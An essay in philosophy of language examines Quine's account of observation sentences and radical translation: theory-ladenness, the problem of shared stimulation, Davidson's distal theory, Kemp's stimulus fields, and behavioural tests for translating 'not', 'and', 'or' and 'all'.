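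The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson doubted that observation could be independent of theory at all. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), he imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill, watching the dawn. Kepler thought the sun stays still and the earth moves, while Tycho thought the sun moves round the earth. Hanson asked whether they see the same thing. He held that seeing is an experience, not a reaction in the eye, so similar images on their retinas would not show that they do. He granted that whenever two scientists see different things in one sense, they see the same thing in another, and he asked which sense tells us more about observation in physics.

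The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew on Hanson a few years later. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he compared a change of scientific theory with the pictures psychologists use to show a switch in perception. A viewer knows that the change is in himself, because he can switch back and forth while holding the same piece of paper. Kuhn warned against expecting such evidence from history. After a revolution, he wrote, the scientist "works in a different world". *What Is Kuhn's Problem?* argues that philosophers have been too quick to equate Hanson's view with Kuhn's, since Hanson thought that scientists can come to see things differently by a rational process.

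If what scientists observe depends on their theories, observation may be unable to decide between those theories. Hanson had described a physicist who looks at a piece of apparatus and sees an X-ray tube, while a beginner sees an object made of glass and metal, with wires and push-buttons. Quine used his 1969 definition to reply that what counts as an observation sentence depends on how wide a community one considers. "That's an X-ray tube" is an observation sentence among physicists, who agree about it at a glance. It is not one for English speakers at large, but they and the physicists can all agree on "That's made of glass and metal". Anyone who wants an absolute standard can use the community of all speakers of the language, or nearly all, to allow for exceptions such as people who are blind.

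Morick suspected that this definition is circular. If "Rabbit" is observational because every member of the community assents to it in front of rabbits, and only people who assent in front of rabbits count as members, then the definition is empty. Quine partly answered this by deciding membership by general fluency in conversation, not by any single sentence. The suspicion is harder to dismiss with small groups. Suppose the members of a sect all say "An angel is near" whenever they hear thunder. The sentence is observational for them, though outsiders would not accept it as evidence of angels. Agreement within a group is useful as evidence only to people who would give the same verdicts, so it matters that we can retreat to a wider community.

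That retreat does not obviously help with Kepler and Tycho, because neither knows less astronomy than the other. Both would assent to "The sun is rising", but Callaway (1991), in *W.V. Quine and the Pursuit of Truth*, thought it plausible that the sentence means different things in the two astronomies, since Kepler must reject it if he takes it literally.

### Sentences taken whole and word by word

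Quine answered cases like this one by saying that people can take an observation sentence in two ways. Taken whole, it is a single response to stimulation, something like a bird's call, and Kepler and Tycho respond alike. Taken word by word, it contains words that also occur in astronomical theory, and the two men disagree about what those theories say of the sun. Callaway summarizes this as the view that in one sense all observation sentences are theory-laden, meaning that they depend on theory, and in another sense none are. A child first learns such sentences as wholes, and the words in them turn up in theories only later, so that in retrospect, Quine wrote, "those once innocent observation sentences are theory-laden indeed".

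This gives Kepler and Tycho a sentence they can agree on, but it does not prove that rival scientists always have one. Whether rivals gave the same verdicts when they looked at the same things is a question about particular episodes in the history of science, and we can't settle it in advance from the definition.

Many observation sentences are not free of theory to begin with. In *Word and Object*, a man mixes two liquids, sees the result turn green and says "There was copper in it," a sentence nobody learns as a baby. In 1960 Quine traced observationality to learning by pointing, but by 1990 he thought that how a speaker learned a sentence did not matter. Callaway reports that many observation sentences are built from sophisticated vocabulary, and that they count as observational because someone *could* have learned them directly.

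A chemist could train a laboratory assistant who knows no chemistry to say "There was copper in it" whenever a certain mixture turns green. The two would then give the same verdicts, though for the assistant the sentence is only a conditioned response. So far, the case supports Quine. A chemist who came in after the mixing might hesitate because he has not seen what went into the test tube, but a modulus long enough to include the mixing removes this difficulty.

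Then the chemist reads that nickel can also turn a solution green. The next day he sees the same tint and withholds judgment, while the assistant says "There was copper in it" as before. The same light has reached both of them, so the chemist's theory has changed which stimulations prompt his assent, not merely how he connects the word "copper" with other words. Quine can reply that the two still agree on "It's green". This seems right, and it keeps observation sentences useful as evidence, but it means a sentence is free of theory only for the purposes of a given dispute. "There was copper in it" can be evidence among people who trust the test, but it becomes open to argument once somebody doubts the test.

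A chemist can usually replace a specialist observation sentence with one that outsiders can also judge. *Pursuit of Truth* gives "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping" as an observation sentence for a limited community. The gas smells of rotten eggs, and Kemp uses "Rotten eggs" as an example of a sentence that the gas prompts people to accept. But Quine conceded that there may be exceptions, such as an uncommon gas whose smell the experts recognize but cannot describe. An outsider would then have to trust the experts or learn the smell.

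### Does a sentence taken whole mean anything?

Ávila accepts the distinction between the two ways of taking a sentence but argues that Quine cannot combine it with what he granted Davidson in the 1990s, that observation sentences are about things in the outside world. In his replies to Davidson, Quine explained that his interest in nerve endings concerned evidence, not meaning. But in 1993 he compared the observation sentence to Janus, the Roman god with two faces. The inward face is the whole sentence as a response to what reaches the speaker's nerves, and the outward face is the sentence taken word by word, in relation to its subject matter.

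Ávila argues from these remarks that if only the outward face concerns things in the world and only the inward face responds to the nerves, then a sentence has meaning only when taken word by word and carries evidence only when taken whole. Two rival scientists who both say yes to it would then have reacted alike without agreeing about anything. A child or translator who does not yet know the separate words would find no meaning to learn, so observation sentences could not be the way into a language.

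The part about the translator seems the weaker of the two. In 1969 Quine described translating an observation sentence as finding that the same range of stimulations would prompt assent to both the sentence and its translation. To do this, the linguist does not have to attribute any content to "Gavagai" beyond the occasions on which people accept it. Quine got into difficulty only when he went on to say that its meaning lay in the outside world.

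The part about evidence is harder to answer, though Quine did link the two ways of taking a sentence through the observation categorical, a standing sentence of the form "Whenever this, that" made from two observation sentences. For example, a person can test "Whenever it snows, it is cold" by giving verdicts on "It's snowing" and "It's cold", each taken whole. A theory of the weather can imply the categorical because the theory uses the same words. Agreement between rival scientists on "It's snowing" and "It's cold" therefore bears on their theories. This does not fully answer Ávila, who wants the evidence for a sentence to bear on it because of what the sentence means. He suggests linking whole sentences to the objects a person consciously perceives. Quine would then have to give up the view that people's contact with the world lies in the stimulation of their receptors.

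### Why the linguist can hardly call the native wrong

In 1960 Quine kept a version of the old doctrine that observation sentences are infallible. He argued that a speaker can go wrong to the extent that his verdict depends on other beliefs and on things he learned in the past. If present stimulation alone decides the verdict, none of these can mislead him. This immunity to error comes in degrees, as observationality does, and it does not guarantee that a rabbit is there when a speaker assents to "Rabbit?". Someone who assents in front of a lifelike model has responded to the pattern of light as other speakers would, but anyone who takes the sentence word by word, as a claim about an animal, will say he is mistaken.

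The linguist cannot yet say that the native is mistaken. Suppose he has translated "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" by comparing verdicts, and the native then assents to "Gavagai?" in front of something the linguist is sure is not a rabbit. To call this a mistake, the linguist would have to know what "Gavagai" means apart from the occasions on which natives accept it, and those occasions are all he has to go on. The disagreement therefore counts against his translation. If it is rare, he may attribute it to interference, or even call the verdict false to keep his translation simple, but Quine thought he should do this very sparingly.

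It doesn't help if the native changes his answer, either. He might say "Evet" to "Gavagai" when something moves in the grass and "Yok" when a rat runs out. "Gavagai" is an occasion sentence, so each answer applies only to the occasion on which he gives it. The record shows only that one stimulation prompted a yes and a later one prompted a no, even though an English speaker would naturally hear him correct himself.

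Quine thought that the linguist could get further by living among the natives and learning their language as a child would. Once bilingual, he can translate "Bachelor" by noticing which native sentence he would accept on the same occasions. If a native calls a man a bachelor and the linguist was at the man's wedding, the linguist can correct him, and in Quine's words he "can bicker with the native as a brother". He can also ask the native how he knew there was a rabbit in the grass, and learn that he could tell from the flies.

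## Can two people share a stimulation?

The linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" because the stimulations that prompt the native to assent to "Gavagai" would prompt the linguist to assent to "Rabbit." This assumes that two people can receive the same stimulation. Quine took that for granted in 1960, had doubts by 1965, and was still revising his answer in the 1990s.

### Whose receptors?

*Word and Object* describes a visual stimulation as a pattern of colored light striking the eye. Kemp (2024), in *Quine, evidence, and our science*, points out that a reader could take this to mean either the light itself, which is outside the body, or the body's reaction to it. Quine later said he had meant the reaction. On this account, a person's stimulation on a given occasion is the set of sensory receptors that fired, in the order they fired.

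On that definition, the native's and the linguist's stimulations each consist of their own receptors. No receptor belongs to both men, so the stimulus meaning of "Rabbit" for the linguist can never equal that of "Gavagai," or of any other native sentence, for the native. Only empty stimulus meanings, which belong to sentences whose verdicts no stimulation changes, could be equal. "Iron is magnetic" might therefore match the native sentence for "Stones are hard."

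The linguist might try to pair each of the native's receptors with one of his own, and count two stimulations as alike when corresponding receptors fire. Quine rejected this in a 1965 lecture. He thought it implausible that people's receptors correspond that closely, and added that whether they do "surely ought not to matter". Two people can agree about rabbits however their nerve endings are arranged. *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony* (Kemp 2017) extends the point to other species. If porpoise squeaks turned out to be a language, we ought to be able to translate it.

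Quine could have avoided the difficulty by moving stimulation back outside the body. He refused because he wanted to explain how people get from the triggering of their senses to scientific theories, and he thought the explanation had to start with the triggering. He changed his account of observation sentences instead.

### One speaker at a time

In 1981 Quine defined observation sentences for a single speaker. A sentence is observational for him if, having once assented to it, he would assent again whenever the same total set of his receptors fired, and likewise for dissent. The definition compares only firings of one person's receptors, so it doesn't matter that no two people share receptors. A sentence is observational for a community if it is observational for each member.

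Lars Bergström, a philosopher at Stockholm, found a gap in this definition, and Kemp traces the objection to a 1988 conference. A sentence could pass the test for every speaker even though different situations prompted their assent. Suppose one villager assents to "Gavagai?" whenever he sees a rabbit, and his neighbor does so whenever he sees a goat. Each is consistent, so the sentence is observational for both, but they will disagree when they look at a rabbit together. Quine's 1969 definition had excluded such sentences by requiring different speakers to agree, but the new one dropped that requirement.

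In 1990 Quine kept the 1981 test for each speaker and restored the requirement that speakers agree in their verdicts when they witness the same occasion. This excludes the villagers' "Gavagai". But the linguist now has to judge whether two people are witnessing the same occasion, and Quine could no longer explain this by saying that they receive the same stimulation.

### Smooth conversation and empathy

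Quine concludes in *Pursuit of Truth* that "we can simply do without" likeness of stimulation between people. "Gavagai" has its own stimulus meaning for the native, as "Rabbit" does for the linguist, and the linguist compares how people use the sentences. He tries saying "Gavagai" where he would have said "Rabbit" in the native's position, and looks for the natives' approval. In the end he judges his whole translation manual by how smoothly he can converse with it.

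The linguist has to imagine what the native can see from where he stands. Quine called this empathy and thought it dominated children's language learning as well. A parent teaching "red" has to notice that the child is looking at the red thing. Quine remarked that people are uncannily good at this, even when they know little about how eyes work.

The philosopher Gary Ebbs objected that Quine was bringing back the mentalism he had always opposed, the explanation of language by private mental states. According to Pearson's *Writing Conversationalists into History* (2022), Quine answered that he was only redescribing what the linguist in *Word and Object* had been doing all along, since that linguist watched behavior and knew nothing about the native's nerve endings. After consulting his longtime colleague Burton Dreben, Quine added that an experimenter can test the standards of similarity on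 which empathy relies.

Vilardo quotes the test from a book Quine published in 1995. Suppose an experimenter rewards a man for pressing a lever when a red light comes on, and later penalizes him for pressing it when an orange light comes on. The experimenter then shows him a light between the two colors. If he presses the lever despite the penalty, the third light is more similar to the red one than to the orange one by his standards. The experimenter can repeat the test with the linguist and see whether they sort the lights the same way, without comparing their receptors.

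This makes empathy respectable as a method, but it doesn't tell us what makes a translation correct. Kemp points out that people also translate written signs, where there may be nobody whose point of view they could imagine. Empathy looks like one way of reaching a translation, and a translator who reached the same translation by educated guessing would be just as correct.

Quine still had to explain why a second rabbit strikes both men as similar to the first even though their nerves differ. In 1996 he answered that natural selection had favored standards of similarity that led creatures to correct expectations, for example about predators and prey, and that people have inherited much the same standards from common ancestors. He called this a preestablished harmony, which was Leibniz's phrase. Kemp accepts the explanation but thinks it leaves out what the two men's agreement consists in.

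### Davidson and the rabbit

Davidson thought that two people share the rabbit itself, not a stimulation. He and Quine argued about this for years, including at a small private meeting at Stanford in 1986. Quine later wrote, as Pearson reports, that he left the meeting "cleansed of any lingering thoughts of shared stimulus meanings", but he did not accept the alternative Davidson set out in *Meaning, Truth and Evidence* (1990).

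When a rabbit runs past, light from it reaches a man's eyes, his nerves fire, and he comes to believe that there is a rabbit. Davidson asked which link in this chain gives the belief its content. He called Quine's answer, the firing of the nerves, a proximal theory because that cause is near the speaker. In Davidson's own distal theory, the rabbit gives the belief its content. On this theory, two people's sentences mean the same if the same objects, events or situations cause, or would cause, them to assent and dissent. The linguist and the native can both see the rabbit, so the receptor problem does not arise.

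Davidson argued that a proximal theory leads to skepticism. If two people had the same nerve firings from very different causes, one of them could be wrong about nearly everything around him even though his beliefs fitted his stimulations perfectly. Anyone who saw that other people could be this mistaken would have to wonder whether he was too. Bergström replies in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism* that the argument assumes different people can have the same stimulus meanings, which nobody should accept. A person could still wonder whether something other than rabbits causes his own stimulations. Bergström thinks Quine would dismiss this doubt because it appeals to a standard of truth higher than science.

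Davidson's other argument is harder to avoid. If a defender of Quine counts different firings in the two men as equivalent, he has to say which firings go together, and the native's go with the linguist's because a rabbit caused both. Davidson called this "a distal theory in transparent disguise". His charge also seems to apply to Quine's 1990 definition. Kemp, who tries to repair Quine's account from within, concedes that witnessing an occasion must include perceiving something in the surroundings, and that this by itself would lead back to Davidson's view.

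### Quine's objections to starting with the rabbit

Quine replied that some observation sentences are not about any object. People agree on "It's dark" as readily as on "Rabbit", but no object in the scene corresponds to the rabbit. Davidson could say that they are responding to the same situation. Quine thought situations were vague, and too much like facts and propositions, which he rejected because nobody had a clear test for when two of them are the same.

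Quine also complained that Davidson assumed what needed explaining, namely how people with different nerves manage to talk about the same public objects. For Quine, responding reliably to rabbits was not enough to count as talking about them. Kemp illustrates this with an imaginary creature that assents to "Rabbit?" when and only when a rabbit is in view, but has no pronouns or other devices for picking out one thing and keeping track of it. On Quine's view, the creature does not refer to rabbits or to anything else.

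Davidson can answer both points. He never limited shared causes to objects, and nightfall is an event that two people can witness together. Quine's definition refers to occasions, which Kemp understands as regions of space and time. If regions are precise enough for Quine, Davidson can also use them and say that two people mean the same by "It's dark" when darkness in the same regions would cause both to assent.

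Davidson can agree that somebody should explain how people come to talk about rabbits, and still use rabbits in his theory of meaning before anyone has done so, just as a doctor can say that an infection caused a fever without knowing how. Kemp suggests an answer of this kind in his 2017 paper, but he thinks Quine would reply that reference is too loosely fixed to do the job, since we could systematically reassign the objects our words refer to without changing the truth of any sentence. That reply concerns the word "rabbit" inside sentences. To compare whole sentences, Davidson needs only the causes of people's assent, and Quine never denied that rabbits are among them.

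### Which cause, and which kind?

The distal theory also has difficulties. Bergström notes that yesterday's rain and today's rain are different events. If the cause fixes the meaning, "It's raining" seems to mean something new each day. Davidson would presumably say that both events are of the same kind, but people could sort events into kinds in countless ways. If the right way is the one that matches how people respond, meaning depends on their responses as well as on the rain.

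Davidson more or less granted this. According to Vilardo, he said that the relevant cause is the one salient to speakers and their interpreters, and he explained salience by the similarity of their responses. This brings him close to Quine, since both accounts require people to find the same things similar, and neither can explain that by the rabbit alone.

Mistakes cause a further problem. Suppose a man sees water falling outside his window and says "It's raining", but the water comes from a lawn sprinkler. His sentence still means that it is raining. Davidson can reply that meaning depends on the situations that usually make a sentence true, so a single mistake does not change it.

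That reply helps less when the mistake is permanent. Bergström imagines a man whose spectacles make green things trigger the receptors that red things used to trigger, so he says "That's red" when he looks at grass. According to the proximal theory, his sentence means what it always did and he is wrong about the grass. According to the distal theory, the sentence now means "That's green" and he is right. Bergström finds the first description more natural, and I think most people would agree if the spectacles were new, but the choice would be less clear after forty years. Bergström doubts that the two theories disagree about any fact.

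### Kemp's stimulus fields

In 2022 Kemp proposed that the linguist match what reaches the surface of the body, at a point between the rabbit and the receptors. This includes physical forces such as light, sound and heat, along with chemicals in the air. The proposal amounts to reading Quine's phrase about light striking the eye in the sense Quine later disowned. The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal had suggested something similar at the 1986 meeting, with photographic plates placed where the speaker stands. Quine was fairly receptive at first, but then objected that the plates were just a figure of speech and covered only vision.

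Kemp replaces stimulus meaning with what he calls a stimulus field. If the speaker's body were removed from a scene and everything else stayed as it was, a hollow would remain. The field lies in a thin layer around that hollow, perhaps a centimeter thick, and lasts as long as the modulus. The linguist describes it with records of the form ⟨O, L, f, v⟩, where O is the sentence he asks, L a location on the body, f the force present there, and v the verdict.

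| Sentence (O) | Location (L) | Force (f) | Verdict (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rotten eggs?" | the nose | hydrogen sulfide | yes |
| "Barking?" | left ear | a recorded sound | no |
| "Rabbit?" | midway between the eyes | a recording of the incoming light | yes |
| "Warm?" | left cheek | 32 °C | yes |

The light recording comes from an imaginary pinhole camera with a field of view 180 degrees wide and 120 degrees high. Touch is more complicated, because the same water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other, depending on how warm each hand already is. Kemp therefore prefers to ask whether something is warmer than what the speaker felt a moment before, since the answer will be the same for both hands. "Solid" needs a different kind of record, because the speaker has to do something, such as grip a baseball.

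With enough records, the linguist can describe the stimulus field of a sentence for one speaker. He then repeats the work with many speakers, matching corresponding parts of their bodies, left cheek to left cheek, and keeps the records that hold for at least 95 percent of them. These records make up the sentence's field for the community, which has an affirmative and a negative half, as a stimulus meaning does. He translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" if the fields of the two sentences nearly match.

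Kemp can define an observation sentence as one whose verdicts correlate with a particular range of forces for most speakers, without the phrase about witnessing the occasion. The linguist could replay the recorded light through virtual-reality goggles and see what prompted the native's assent. Since the forces are outside everyone's body, two scientists can also have the same evidence, which Quine's account in terms of receptors ruled out.

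Kemp offers this as a thought experiment, and it has to be one, because two people standing side by side never get exactly the same light. The linguist can apply the 95 percent rule only if he plays the same recording to everybody or treats nearly identical recordings as one. The 95 percent figure is a suggestion, and changing it can change the result. If one speaker in ten could not tell red from green, the scenes where this mattered would drop out of the field of "Red" at 95 percent and stay in at 90.

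The fields do not remove the difference that the rabbit-fly causes. A poor glimpse with a fly nearby still belongs to the field of "Gavagai" but not to that of "Rabbit". Kemp has removed the differences that come from people's bodies, so an exact match is now possible, but differences in what people know will usually prevent it. The linguist still has to accept a close enough match.

### How firmly does "Gavagai" translate now?

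In 1960 Quine explained both how the linguist finds a translation for an observation sentence and what makes the translation correct. The receptor problem damages only the second explanation, because the linguist finds his translation by comparing verdicts, without examining anyone's nerves. If a rival linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Goat", he will expect the native to say yes when the next goat appears, but the native will say "Yok" (no).

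When Quine stopped relying on shared stimulus meaning, he lost only a neat definition of what "Gavagai" and its translation share. The evidence for the translation is as good as it was in 1960, because the linguist can still check "Gavagai" by itself in front of a rabbit, before he has translated anything else. He cannot do this with "Bachelor" or "Iron is magnetic". Vilardo says that Quine also gave up the firmer factual basis for translation. That would be right if smooth conversation were the only test left, because Quine held that conflicting manuals can all fit everything the natives are disposed to say.

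Bergström offers two ways to define sameness of meaning without comparing different people's receptors. On the simpler one, two people mean the same by their sentences if they are disposed to give the same verdicts on the same occasions. Each person's receptors still explain his own verdicts. On the other, the linguist learns the native language until he can converse fluently and predict what the natives will do. "Gavagai" means the same as "Rabbit" if both sentences then have the same stimulus meaning for him. This is ingenious, but the linguist can find out whether he has learned to use "Gavagai" as the natives do only by comparing verdicts with them on shared occasions. The simpler proposal therefore seems more basic.

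On all these accounts, "Gavagai" translates as "Rabbit" for ordinary speakers in ordinary light. The accounts differ on cases like the man with the spectacles, where even an observation sentence has two defensible translations. So Quine's phrase "firmly enough" is about right for how observation sentences can be translated, while "determinately" is a little too strong.

The translation also depends on people sorting scenes in much the same way. Kemp considers aliens whose senses are entirely different from ours, so that we could never judge a scene together with them. If they responded to magnetic fields, a linguist with the right instruments might still discover which changes in the field prompted their assent. He could then translate one of their simplest sentences as "The magnetic field is getting stronger", but he would have to read a dial before he could agree with it.

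## How much of logic can be translated?

A linguist who has translated "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" may still not know how to say "That isn't a rabbit." In 1960, Quine thought the linguist could translate "not", "and" and "or" directly from the native's assent and dissent, but he considered the translation of "all", "some" and "is the same as" uncertain. Readers easily conclude that he thought this about all logical words, because he is best known for arguing that evidence for translation runs out soon after observation sentences.

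### Tests for "not", "and" and "or"

Logicians call these three words truth functions, because the truth of a compound sentence made with one of them depends only on whether its parts are true. Quine's tests use assent and dissent in place of truth and falsity:

- **Negation.** A construction expresses "not" if it turns any short sentence that a speaker accepts into one that he rejects, and the reverse.
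- **Conjunction.** A construction expresses "and" if a speaker assents to the compound when, and only when, he would assent to each part.
- **Alternation** (the logician's "or", which allows both parts to be true). A construction expresses "or" if a speaker dissents from the compound when, and only when, he would dissent from each part.

Suppose the linguist has noticed that the natives put the particle "mu" in front of a sentence, and "ket" or "dor" between two sentences. He already knows the native sentences for "Rabbit" and "White", so he shows an informant four animals and asks about each sentence alone and in combination.

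| Animal | "Rabbit?" | "White?" | "Mu rabbit?" | "Rabbit ket white?" | "Rabbit dor white?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White rabbit | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Brown rabbit | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| White goat | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Brown goat | no | no | yes | no | no |

Adding "mu" to a sentence always reverses the native's verdict, so "mu" passes the test for "not". "Ket" passes the test for "and", and "dor" passes the test for "or". The case of the brown rabbit is enough to show that "ket" does not mean "or", since the native accepts one of the parts but rejects the compound.

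Quine asked for short sentences because people lose track of long ones. Once the linguist has identified "ket", he can let it join sentences of any length, and he need not revise that identification if an informant gets confused by a compound with twelve parts.

The linguist can translate "and" before he can translate most of the sentences it joins. Suppose the native always says yes to one standing sentence and no to another, and the linguist can translate neither. If "ket" means "and", the native should say no when the linguist joins the two sentences with "ket" and asks about the result without showing the native anything.

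Quine added that English words such as "and" and "or" only roughly match the logical functions. "He took off his boots and went in" suggests an order of events, and a waiter who offers soup or salad does not usually mean both. The tests identify what logicians mean by these words, and Quine thought that a linguist who had found a construction that passed them could ask for nothing more.

Similar tests are possible for every other truth function. With them, the linguist can work out which compounds, called tautologies, a speaker should accept whatever his verdicts on the parts. For example, "Mu (rabbit ket mu rabbit)" gets a yes for all four animals. Quine concluded that the tests completely settle this part of a people's logic.

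### A people who accept contradictions

The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had proposed that some peoples have a "prelogical" mentality, though he eventually gave the idea up. Quine considered the extreme case, a report that certain natives accept as true some sentence of the form "p and not p". By his tests, the report has to be wrong. A native who accepts "p and not p" must accept both "p" and "not p". But accepting "not p" means rejecting "p", so he would be accepting and rejecting the same sentence. If the natives do say yes to the sentence, the translator has misidentified "and" or "not", or "p" means something different in its two occurrences.

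Translators already reason this way with familiar languages. The Spanish "No hay nada" is word for word "There isn't nothing", but they treat "no" and "nada" as two halves of a single negative rather than conclude that Spaniards ignore the rule that two negatives cancel out. When an English speaker answers a question with "Yes and no", his listeners assume that he takes the question in two senses. Quine notes that the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski avoided attributing contradictions to the islanders he studied by translating the same term differently in different places. Another anthropologist, Edmund Leach, objected, but Quine thought the dispute produced no clear rule for such cases.

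The obvious objection is that the linguist will find every people logical because he rejects any translation that makes them illogical. Quine conceded that "better translation imposes our logic upon them", and said this would beg the question of whether they are prelogical "if there were a question to beg". He thought there was none because he could not see what would make "and" and "not" correct translations of a people's words if those people accepted contradictions.

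Quine also gave a more general reason that applies outside logic. When a speaker seems to say something startlingly false, the listener should suspect a difference of language, because bad translation is more likely than extreme silliness. This is a claim about likelihood, so a translator with enough evidence might still decide that the speaker was being silly. But under Quine's tests, a translator can never decide this about a short contradiction unless the speaker is confused.

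Adam Morton doubted the general rule. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine wrote that when someone who rejects standard logic "tries to deny the doctrine he only changes the subject". Quine defended this with the maxim "save the obvious", meaning that a translation should keep obvious truths obvious. In *Denying the Doctrine and Changing the Subject* (1973), Morton pointed out that the maxim rules out natives who accept contradictions only if it forbids translating any sentence they accept into an obvious falsehood. That is far too strict as a rule for every subject, since people once accepted that the earth was flat, and nobody translates them as having meant something else.

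Morton agreed that Quine's diagnosis is sometimes right. He described a Montana dialect whose speakers say "Butte is in Montana or Missoula is too" and infer from it that Butte is in Montana. They plainly mean "and" by "or", and it would be foolish to attribute a strange theory of alternatives to them. Quine's tests support the same translation, since these speakers assent to the compound only when they assent to both parts.

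The case is harder if the natives use "mu" just as we use "not" when they talk about rabbits, weather and relatives, but in one ritual everybody assents both to "The ancestor is here" and to "Mu the ancestor is here". By the strict test, "mu" is not negation, at least in the ritual. A follower of Morton might translate it as "not" throughout and explain what the natives believe about ancestors. Quine let the linguist translate "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" when their stimulus meanings were only close, and it is not clear why "mu" should have to meet a higher standard. But a linguist who allows an exception has to decide whether "mu" means something else in the ritual, or still means "not" and the natives' beliefs about ancestors explain why they assent to both sentences. The natives' verdicts fit both descriptions.

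### Why the same method fails for "all"

The linguist might hope to go on to sentences such as "All rabbits are timid". Here "rabbits" and "timid" are terms, not whole sentences, so he cannot get a verdict on each part and see how they combine. Quine considered a test that uses stimulus meanings instead. Take two occasion sentences, F and G. A construction would express "All F are G" if a speaker assents to the compound just when two conditions hold:

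1. Every stimulation that would prompt him to assent to F would also prompt him to assent to G.
2. Every stimulation that would prompt him to dissent from G would also prompt him to dissent from F.

This seems to work with "Rabbit" and "Animal". Anything that looks enough like a rabbit to get a yes to "Rabbit?" will also get a yes to "Animal?", and anything that gets a no to "Animal?" will get a no to "Rabbit?".

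The test fails for the sentence "All Indian nickels are buffalo nickels". "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" are two names for an old American five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so the sentence is true, and Quine imagines a novice who believes it. But some stimulations would still prompt the novice to assent to "Indian nickel" and not to "Buffalo nickel", for example, if he saw a coin with an Indian's head turn over to show an eagle. Such stimulations count even if no such coin exists, because the test covers possible coins as well as actual ones, while the sentence is only about actual coins.

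The test is also too lenient. A rabbit stage is a brief part of a rabbit's life, such as one second of it. Anyone who sees a rabbit is seeing a stage of one, so the same stimulations prompt assent to "Rabbit" and to "Rabbit stage". "All rabbits are rabbit stages" therefore passes the test, but it is false because a rabbit lasts longer than any one of its stages.

The corresponding test for "Some F are G" would require that at least one stimulation prompt assent to both "F" and "G". It has the same faults. A dyed rabbit, or a good picture of one, would prompt assent to "Rabbit" and to "Green", so "Some rabbits are green" would pass even if no rabbit had ever been green. "Some rabbits are rabbit stages" would also pass.

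Quine thought no better test of this kind would help, because the truth of an "all" or "some" sentence depends on which objects its terms apply to, and stimulus meanings do not determine this. "Is the same as" raises the same problem. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit twice, a minute apart, and asks a question that he thinks means "Is this the same as that?" The native says yes. He says no when the linguist points to two different rabbits. These answers fit the translation "is the same rabbit as", but they fit "is a stage of the same rabbit as" equally well if the native is talking about rabbit stages. Quine put plural endings in the same group, since they too help English speakers pick out and count objects.

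### What the failed test does define

Quine introduced the word "pars" for a construction that a speaker accepts exactly when the two conditions hold. Roughly, "F pars G" means that every F is part of the fusion of the Gs, the single scattered object made up of all of them. If F and G name single things, it means roughly that the first is part of the second.

This removes the trouble with rabbit stages. The native rightly assents to "Rabbit pars rabbit stage", because all the rabbit stages together make up the same scattered object as all the rabbits. Every rabbit is part of that object, however the native divides it up.

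The nickels are still a problem. Every Indian nickel is part of the fusion of the buffalo nickels, but the novice would not accept "Indian nickel pars buffalo nickel", because he would give different verdicts on a coin with an eagle on the back. This is why Quine said that "pars" only approximately expresses the part relation. Even so, he found that the theory of parts and wholes, which the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski called mereology, lends itself to tests of behavior better than the logic of "all" and "some" does. This is surprising, because logic textbooks usually treat "all" as more basic than "part of". It follows from the linguist's evidence, since he can see how much of the scene is rabbit before he knows what the natives count as one rabbit.

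### Adding a third verdict

The tests for "not", "and" and "or" assume that the native answers yes or no, although Quine had always allowed that a speaker may do neither. He revised the tests in *The Roots of Reference* (1974), while explaining how children learn these words. The revised tests use three verdicts: assent, dissent and abstention. Gutiérrez Ramírez (2008) sets out the change in detail in *Quine y su rechazo a las lógicas no clásicas*.

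For example, suppose someone rolls a die under a cup and nobody has looked. A sensible person abstains from both "It is even" and "It is odd", but he rejects "It is even and odd", since no number is both. He also abstains from both "It is even" and "It is above three", but here he abstains from the compound too, because the die may or may not show a four or a six. His verdicts on the compounds differ even though his verdicts on the parts are the same.

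"Or" behaves in a similar way. He accepts "It is even or odd" without looking. He abstains from "It is even or above three", which would be false if the die showed a one or a three. Only "not" is still fixed, since anyone who abstains from a sentence also abstains from its negation. The verdicts combine as follows, in whichever order the parts come:

| Verdicts on the two parts | "p and q" | "p or q" |
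|---|---|---|
| assent, assent | assent | assent |
| assent, abstain | abstain | assent |
| assent, dissent | dissent | assent |
| abstain, abstain | **abstain or dissent** | **abstain or assent** |
| abstain, dissent | dissent | abstain |
| dissent, dissent | dissent | dissent |

Quine's own example was an animal that the speaker cannot make out. The speaker abstains from both "It's a mouse" and "It's a chipmunk" but rejects their conjunction. If "It's in the kitchen" replaces "It's a chipmunk", the speaker may abstain from the conjunction as well.

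As worded, the 1960 tests for "and" and "or" still hold. In the table, the speaker assents to "p and q" only when he assents to both parts, and dissents from "p or q" only when he dissents from both. But passing the test no longer shows that a particle means "and". If "ket" meant "I can tell that both are so", the native would still assent to the compound exactly when he assented to each part. The linguist can detect the difference with the die, because the native would dissent from "Even ket above three", where someone who meant "and" would abstain. Abstentions give the linguist evidence that he lacked in 1960, but because of them he can no longer work out the verdict on every compound from the verdicts on its parts.

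Some of the gap is easy to fill. Gutiérrez Ramírez notes that "mouse" and "chipmunk" are a loaded pair, because whatever is one cannot be the other. If the linguist used only sentences without such a connection, the speaker would presumably abstain from the compound whenever he abstained from both parts. With observation sentences, the linguist can often discover a connection himself. He can roll the die in plain view many times, and nobody will say yes to both "even" and "odd". But he cannot do this with most standing sentences, because speakers' verdicts on them do not vary with the scene.

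Quine accepted that the verdicts do not settle everything. In the passage that Gutiérrez Ramírez quotes, Quine treats the patterns in the table as more primitive than the true "and" and "or" of logic. A child can learn these patterns by generalizing from how people behave. Truth and falsity belong to a later, more theoretical stage, and people learn from theory how to judge the cases in the middle of the table.

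### Berger's criticism

The philosopher Alan Berger argued that this concession undermines what Quine had said in 1960. If people need theory to complete the meaning of "and" and "or", behavioral evidence does not fully determine how to translate them, and the indeterminacy of translation affects these words too.

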